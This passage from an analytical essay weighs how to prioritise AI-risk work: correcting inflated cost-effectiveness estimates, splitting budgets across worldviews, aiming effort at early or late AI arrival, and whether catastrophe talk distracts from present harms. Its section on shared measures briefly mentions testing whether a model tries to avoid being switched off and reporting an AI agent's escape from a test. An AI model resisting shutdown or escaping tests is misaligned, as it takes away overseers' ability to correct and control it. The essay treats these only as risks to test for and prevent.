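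$$\text{corrected value}=\alpha\times\text{estimate}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{prior},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_e/\sigma_t)^2},$$

where *σₑ* is the spread of the errors and *σₜ* is the spread of the true values. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), uses a spread of 100 lives per $1 million for the true values, and error spreads of 50 for well-studied projects and 200 for speculative ones. The prior is zero. In the table, the first two rows apply these figures to a pair of invented estimates, and the third row supposes that the true values of speculative projects vary more widely:

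| Project | Estimate | *σₜ* | *σₑ* | *α* | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 250 | 100 | 50 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Speculative | 600 | 100 | 200 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Speculative, with more varied true values | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0.8 | 480 |

The speculative project looked more than twice as good as the well-studied one, but it is clearly worse after the correction. titotal simulated a funder choosing among fifteen projects of each kind. When she trusted the raw estimates, she chose a speculative project 93% of the time, though a well-studied one was usually the better choice. When she applied the correction, she chose a well-studied project 90% of the time and saved more lives.

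The third row shows why the correction is difficult. A funder who believes that speculative projects vary more in how much good they do should barely correct the estimate, so the speculative project still ranks higher. But she has to judge the spread of true values because she can't observe it directly. titotal accepts this and adds that a poor correction can introduce errors of its own.

The shape of the curve matters even more for extreme claims. If the error is as large as the estimate and *σₜ* is 100, an estimate of 1,000 lives shrinks to 10, while an estimate of 10,000 shrinks to 1. This result, in which the larger claim ends up with the smaller value, depends on a bell curve that makes a project that really saves 1,000 lives practically impossible. The eradication of smallpox was far outside the range of ordinary health projects, and a funder whose curve ruled it out would have been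 badly overprecise. If the curve gives rare successes a higher probability, extreme estimates shrink less.

So the curse is a good reason to mark down Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a trillion lives per $100, but we can't work out from it how large the reduction should be. GiveWell makes a rough correction of this kind for deworming. It multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13, because most of the evidence that the treatment raises incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. If a funder applied the same factor to the AI estimate that counts only people alive today, the cost would rise from $12,500 to about $96,000 per life. That is still far below the $13 million per life used in American cost-benefit tests, but well above the cost of saving a life with bednets.

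### Dividing the budget

A funder who finds both sides plausible can split the money between them. Open Philanthropy adopted a version of this approach in 2016 and called it worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs, for example that future generations matter as much as people alive today and that we can affect their prospects. The funder gives each plausible worldview part of the budget and spends that part as well as she can by that worldview's standards.

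Dividing a budget between worldviews in proportion to one's confidence in each can greatly reduce the good it is expected to do. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to a longtermist worldview on which a dollar for AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for bednets, and a 90% chance to a worldview on which AI safety does no good. A dollar for AI safety then does 100 times as much good in expectation as a dollar for bednets. If she spends 90% of her budget on bednets and 10% on AI safety, she can expect to do 89% less good than if she spent it all on AI safety.

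However, it isn't clear that she can measure both worldviews in the same units, as that calculation does. If she instead scores the best use of a dollar on each worldview as 1, AI safety gets 0.1 and bednets get 0.9, and she should spend everything on bednets. Neither worldview determines which scale to use. By dividing the budget, she avoids risking all of it on that choice.

Karnofsky has described a style of reasoning, "cluster thinking", that limits the influence of extreme numbers. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising. (A reader quotes the passage in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of titotal's essay.) This protects a funder if the argument has a hidden flaw, but if the argument is right, she will act on only a tiny fraction of the true difference between the causes.

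Diminishing returns are a less controversial reason to divide the money, since the first million spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth. Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim to the world of 2021, when very little money went to these risks, and they aren't sure it would still hold if a tenth of the world's income were spent on them. But to justify a particular split, we need to know how fast returns diminish. If each doubling of a cause's budget did the same amount of good, and the stakes were 100 to 1 in favour of AI safety, 99% of the money should go to AI safety.

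The shares are partly arbitrary as well. A funder who counts global health and farm animal welfare as two worldviews may give them twice as much as one who counts them as a single concern for present suffering. Fixed shares can also waste money. If the AI budget has no good projects this year and the malaria budget has run out, a loan from the first to the second could serve both worldviews, and a funder who forbids it will leave people without mosquito nets and help no one.

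## Should effort be aimed at early or late arrival?

Someone who decides to spend money or time on transformative AI still has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. For each possible date *t*, a project's value depends on the probability *P* that AI arrives then, the leverage *L* of work in that case (how much one unit of effort changes the outcome), and the chance *F* that the project pays off in time. Its expected value is the sum over all the dates:

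$$V=\sum_t P(t)\times L(t)\times F(t).$$

Suppose one project takes a year and another takes six. If AI arrives within three years, the short project has an 80% chance of producing results in time and the long one has none. If AI takes four to ten years, the short project always produces results in time and the long one does so 60% of the time. If AI takes longer than that, both always do. A forecaster who expects AI early gives the three periods probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and one who expects it late gives them 5%, 25% and 70%.

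With equal leverage in every period, the early forecaster values the short project at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90 and the long one at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.38. The long project must therefore do 2.4 times as much good when it succeeds to be the better choice. The table also includes a case where leverage is 3 in the first period, 1 in the second and 1/3 in the third:

| Timeline | Leverage | One-year project | Six-year project | How many times as much good the long project must do |
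|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Equal | 0.90 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Early | Falling | 1.57 | 0.25 | 6.4 |
| Late | Equal | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Late | Falling | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.6 |

For a forecaster who expects early arrival, the assumption about leverage matters more than the choice of timeline. Few people have tried to estimate leverage, though forecasters have argued about arrival dates for years.

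### When different kinds of work are worth most

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) begins by arguing that our near-sightedness about the future is a reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

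Other work is worth more if it comes early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. A person who trains early has longer to use the skills. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research has to happen in a fixed order, so extra people can't always make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered.

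He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on finding the right direction and building capacity, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing. His advice relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, but near-sightedness is a much smaller problem for AI that might arrive in two years.

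Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of the specific research straight away. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many more will have time to prepare if it arrives late. If extra work has diminishing returns, each person's contribution matters more if AI arrives soon.

His model assumes that we know very little about how hard the safety problem is, so its difficulty could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and one more year of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the effort that people put in before AI arrives. Let *S* stand for arrival within twenty years and *L* for arrival in the fifty years after that, and let *n* measure how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The value of work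 on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is

$$\frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{n_S}{n_L}\times\frac{r_L}{r_S}.$$

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and the medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival.

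His second model reverses the result by assuming that work attracts more work. If the effort on a problem grows exponentially, someone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher in every later year. That 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the large future workforce no longer counts against work on late arrival. Only the work already done, *h*, still matters:

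$$\frac{p_S}{p_L}\times\frac{h_L}{h_S}=0.22\times3=0.66.$$

Work on late arrival is then about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded only weakly that early arrival deserved more attention. Eight researchers estimated the probabilities and five estimated each of the other ratios. Their estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest figures and 153 with all the highest. Many forecasters now think early arrival is much more likely than those researchers did. If both periods are equally likely and nothing else has changed, the two models give 15 and 3, which both favour early arrival.

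He also suspected that embarrassment keeps people away from this work. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will look foolish in 99 cases out of 100, even if preparing was the right choice.

### The case for aiming early

In reply to Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but argued that most should focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His main reason is that a person's work can make more difference if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles ours, with much the same companies, methods and political leaders. He also thinks early arrival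 is riskier, and that work on it usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work on late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

Extra effort doesn't always achieve more where the risk is greater. Suppose the chance of a good outcome, *s*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases. A little more effort then raises *s* in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is 50%. If *s* is 50% with early arrival and 90% with late arrival, the extra effort achieves 2.8 times as much in the early case. The ratio is reversed if *s* is 10% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival. Someone who is very pessimistic about early arrival therefore has a reason to aim at late arrival. Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his argument is sensitive to his views on risk.

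His claim that early work carries over is more convincing for research than for some other activities. A tool for detecting deception in today's models may still help in 2035. But one reader replied that AI companies also cite early arrival as a reason to stay at the forefront, and then speed up the technology's development.

The newsletter Multiplier applies Greenblatt's arguments to a choice between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree. In this example, the degree makes a person 40% more effective each year until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options have the same total effect, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness.

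A single date is misleading, partly because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after any milestone. Greenblatt put roughly 15% of the importance of those decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. Up to 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. If leverage before 2029 is three times what it is in the following eight years, the job's score rises to 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90 while the degree's stays at 63. The factor of three is a crude guess, adapted from a survey that asked a slightly different question, but any factor above 1.2 makes the job the better choice.

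### Who should aim later?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and how well it would go may also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Two researchers roughly estimated the value of a future without a takeover if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. One valued the 2035 scenario 29% more than the 2027 one, and the other valued it 54% more, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 could let a handful of people seize power. Both rated 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian countries to have more influence by then.

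On these figures, someone should aim at a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce the risk of takeover about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as with a 2035 arrival. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists plausibly can, because there will be too few of them if AI arrives soon. Funders may do better to aim nearer 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, may do best to aim at 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. Greenblatt has some sympathy for this last argument but doesn't currently accept it.

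The figures are little more than guesses, and Forethought admits that it could have favoured 2027 if it had done the same exercise on another day. The advice about who should focus on early arrival and who should focus on late arrival is more reliable, because it depends mostly on how quickly each kind of resource can be put to use.

A funder who aims at 2035 may still do best to spend some of her money sooner. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated how fast funders should spend to give AI the best chance of going well. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% of their capital a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. In their model, funders who expected early arrival rarely did best by saving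 for late arrival. However, in another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with a short timeline, so these rates depend heavily on how the modeller sets up the problem.

### Ord's case for long projects

By 2026 Ord's timeline was much shorter than the one he used in 2014, but he still recommends some slow work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, which reduces the book's expected value by 20%. If an option that takes five to ten years looks best before considering timelines, Ord guesses that it will still be best about half the time after considering them, because a person's best option is often several times as good as the second best.

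The 80% figure assumes that work has equal leverage whenever AI arrives. If work has three times the leverage when AI arrives within five years, the early case contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the later case 0.8, for a total of 1.4. The book then keeps only 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of that total. Ord accepts that work done now may be worth more because the field is neglected, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

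Slow projects can make up for the loss if they grow. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined it. But Ord chose a success, and many new organisations never grow.

Long projects also have to suit a world we can't yet predict. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the AI industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulators. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on today's leading companies and politicians. He also warns them against making statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by then.

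Ord thinks governments should do more to hedge against early arrival. A minister who hears that experts disagree may feel free to choose whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks specialists in AI safety, by contrast, already hedge strongly against early arrival and may have gone too far. These two views are consistent because of diminishing returns, since an extra person usually achieves most where other people have done, and will do, the least. But nobody seems to have measured how the specialists divide their time, and Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most of those outside technical research are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within a year.

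### If AI arrives in 2027, or in 2050

Ord's book is a simple way to compare the forecasts. In this table, the chances of AI arriving before the book takes effect are Ord's own figure and rough guesses for the other two:

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives first | Value kept with equal leverage | Value kept if early leverage is triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 75% | 25% | 10% |
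| Ord | 20% | 80% | 57% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 7% | 93% | 82% |

If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, most books, doctorates and new research fields will come too late. Jurkovic recommends that people without technical skills press AI companies or the state of California to pause or slow development within six to twelve months, and turn to the federal government if a serious enough incident occurs. Outside technical experts could measure how far AI has automated AI research and investigate dangerous behaviour. Jurkovic would still have some people work on keeping the first automated researchers under control, in case no pause happens.

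A pause would also make slower work more valuable by changing the probabilities in the allocation rule. If it moved 20 percentage points of the early forecaster's probability from the first three years to the next seven, the six-year project's value would rise from 0.38 to 0.50, assuming equal leverage. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. Dario Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes companies can build AI safely.

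If the expert panel's forecast of 2050 is right, transformative AI is 24 years away, almost as far off as Ord assumed in 2014, and much of his advice from then applies again. Forethought's examples of work that suits late arrival include reaching out to students, supporting junior politicians who may later hold senior office, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China. A campaign that had staked its reputation on AI arriving in 2027 would probably find it harder to get people to listen in the 2030s.

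Wrongly expecting late arrival is harder to correct than wrongly expecting early arrival. Someone who prepares for 2050 can't start over if AI arrives in 2027, but someone who prepares for 2027 can start a slower project in 2029 if AI hasn't arrived. The delay may still set the project back considerably if it depends on growth. A research field that grows by 20% a year and starts two years late will be about 30% smaller in any later year than if it had started on time.

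## Does concern about AI catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Preparing for transformative AI may draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. Critics say that the more people talk about machines that might one day end humanity, the less they notice biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs.

Many critics argued in 2023 that concern about AI catastrophe draws attention from present harms. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a preoccupation with "long-term imagined risks" is unfair to people AI already harms and bad for the environment. For example, they cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

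Two months later, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. This objection was strong against people who thought the danger was decades away, but it is weaker now that a reasonable forecast gives a substantial chance of the danger arriving in the next two or three years.

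A June 2023 editorial in Nature, partly reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that doomsday talk benefits AI companies. It said that if governments believe in an all-powerful machine, they will compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. According to a reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

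The part about competition has held up fairly well. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he worries that China would gain an advantage. The part about regulation looks weaker. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 59% held both views. Company leaders may still have mixed motives, though that wouldn't make their warnings false. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown was a "strategic retreat".

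### Worry, agenda space and money

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about the future distracts society from the "discussion, research and regulation" of present risks. People can perhaps worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but parliaments have limited time and research institutes have limited staff. We therefore can't infer the effects on laws or budgets from an experiment on worry.

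*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best experiment on worry. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some people read no headlines. The others read five, with short introductions, about either AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what the news was about.

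People who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one. Here is how those headlines changed people's ratings:

| Rating | First study to ask | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
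| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few effects would have looked significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the figures in the table were clearly significant: both increases for catastrophe and the +0.18 for immediate harms.

The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only sign of distraction, and it just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study didn't reproduce it. That study's *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Immediate harms also remained the bigger concern throughout. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

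*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is closer to what she and Gilardi found.

Reading five headlines once is very different from reading about extinction for years. The participants could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, while an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about biased hiring software. To test whether concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms, we would need to compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about immediate harms instead, then follow both groups for months to see what they read, gave money to and asked of politicians.

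### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists proposed a general version of the argument that worrying about AI catastrophe distracts from present harms long before the debate about AI. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so a new danger leaves less worry for old ones. Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006.

The pandemic was a much harsher test than a set of headlines. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same group of British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that COVID-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention, and found that as people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less.

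Research on agenda-setting, which studies how issues become prominent, also suggests that attention is limited. Jian-Hua Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) followed American opinion on the Gulf War, the recession and the budget deficit, and found that issues could gain prominence at one another's expense. Part of this effect comes from the polling question, because if each person may name only one "most important problem", everyone who switches to the war has to drop another issue.

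Many voters who worry about AI do not treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out, while about 2% thought it likely and named AI. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else.

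Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. If every voter named two issues, AI made up only 3% of the answers, so fear of extinction can't have displaced many other concerns. By October, AI had become more prominent in the midterm campaigns, but Ortutay and Sanders report that this was partly because of data centres, which are a present concern.

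Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have an interest in which messages work. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophe would benefit from talking more about present harms.

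Distraction is more plausible among politicians. *Big bang, low bar* reports that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The same article says that a focus on immediate harms can also neglect people in poorer countries. Kenya, for example, had serious trouble with online misinformation before language models existed.

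Whether present harms lose out depends on how much the agenda grows. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Concern about catastrophe then raises the total to sixteen, half of them about catastrophe. Present harms now get eight hearings instead of ten. If the total had risen to twenty-four, they would have got twelve. In general, if catastrophe takes a share *c* of the new total, present harms lose time unless the total has grown by a factor of at least

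$$\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

With half the hearings on catastrophe, the total must double. Nobody can work out from a survey of worried citizens whether it has.

The same reasoning applies to money, except that the money for AI safety may come from a cause unrelated to AI. If a foundation moves $10 million from malaria to AI safety, research on biased algorithms loses nothing, though people with malaria may be badly harmed. That research does lose an opportunity when a university gives its only new AI post to someone who studies loss of control over AI. I expect competition to be strongest for skilled people, because training them takes years, while a worried donor can give more tomorrow.

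### Shared and conflicting measures

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that researchers were wrong to divide into two camps and should pay more attention to what connects them. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

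Independent testing and incident reporting could help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. A tester could check whether a model rejects qualified women for jobs and whether it tries to avoid being switched off. These tests have little in common, but both require access to the model before release and some power to delay that release. Similarly, a hospital could report a wrong diagnosis to the same register that a company uses to report an AI agent's escape from a test, and investigators might find a common cause.

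Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. Two-thirds of researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and no lawsuit can follow an accident that kills everyone, so the threat of being sued gives companies far too little reason to guard against catastrophes.

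Other measures help with one concern and hurt the other. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed wanted advanced models to be open source. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias, and no single company controls it, but its developer can't recall it after someone discovers a dangerous use. Companies could watch users' conversations for signs of a planned biological attack, but that would mean more surveillance. Already, 63% of voters think AI hurts privacy (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

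A pause on frontier development would leave many present harms untouched, since employers could keep screening applicants with the models they already have, and rules about hiring software would do almost nothing about a dangerous system inside a laboratory. A government that wants to address both problems will need some laws that help with only one, and those laws will compete for parliamentary time.

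### What the public and AI researchers want

In 2026, Americans' priorities depended heavily on how pollsters asked about them. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, adults rated each aim separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China.

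When people had to choose, they leaned towards nearer or more familiar dangers. Voters worried more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The Quinnipiac result doesn't show that people rank present harms above catastrophe, because the 52% could include people worried about a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

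The Quinnipiac polls also offer a rough check, outside of experiments, on the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. Warnings about rogue AI agents had spread by September, yet 53% of Americans still thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. News about catastrophe evidently hadn't replaced ordinary worries, although we can't know what people would have said without it.

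AI researchers' answers depend on the question too. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them and asked what one thing worried them most:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers. The figure is low partly because of how they sorted the answers. They put the fear that AI will make important decisions without sharing our interests in a separate category, "alignment and control". Together the two categories come to about 7%, the same as jobs. The survey is older than its date suggests, because the researchers answered in June and July 2024, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part.

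The 3.4% is also consistent with the AI Impacts survey in which half of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similar disaster. A researcher can give those odds and still worry most about misinformation, because she can already see it.

People closer to the most advanced systems give loss of control a higher priority. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewers had looked for people who worked at leading AI companies or had published on self-improving AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated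 AI development. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask for an immediate halt.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a September Quinnipiac poll of the public, 47% said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. But support for a slowdown doesn't show which harm people have in mind. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, and he could support the same slowdown as a researcher who fears losing control of AI.
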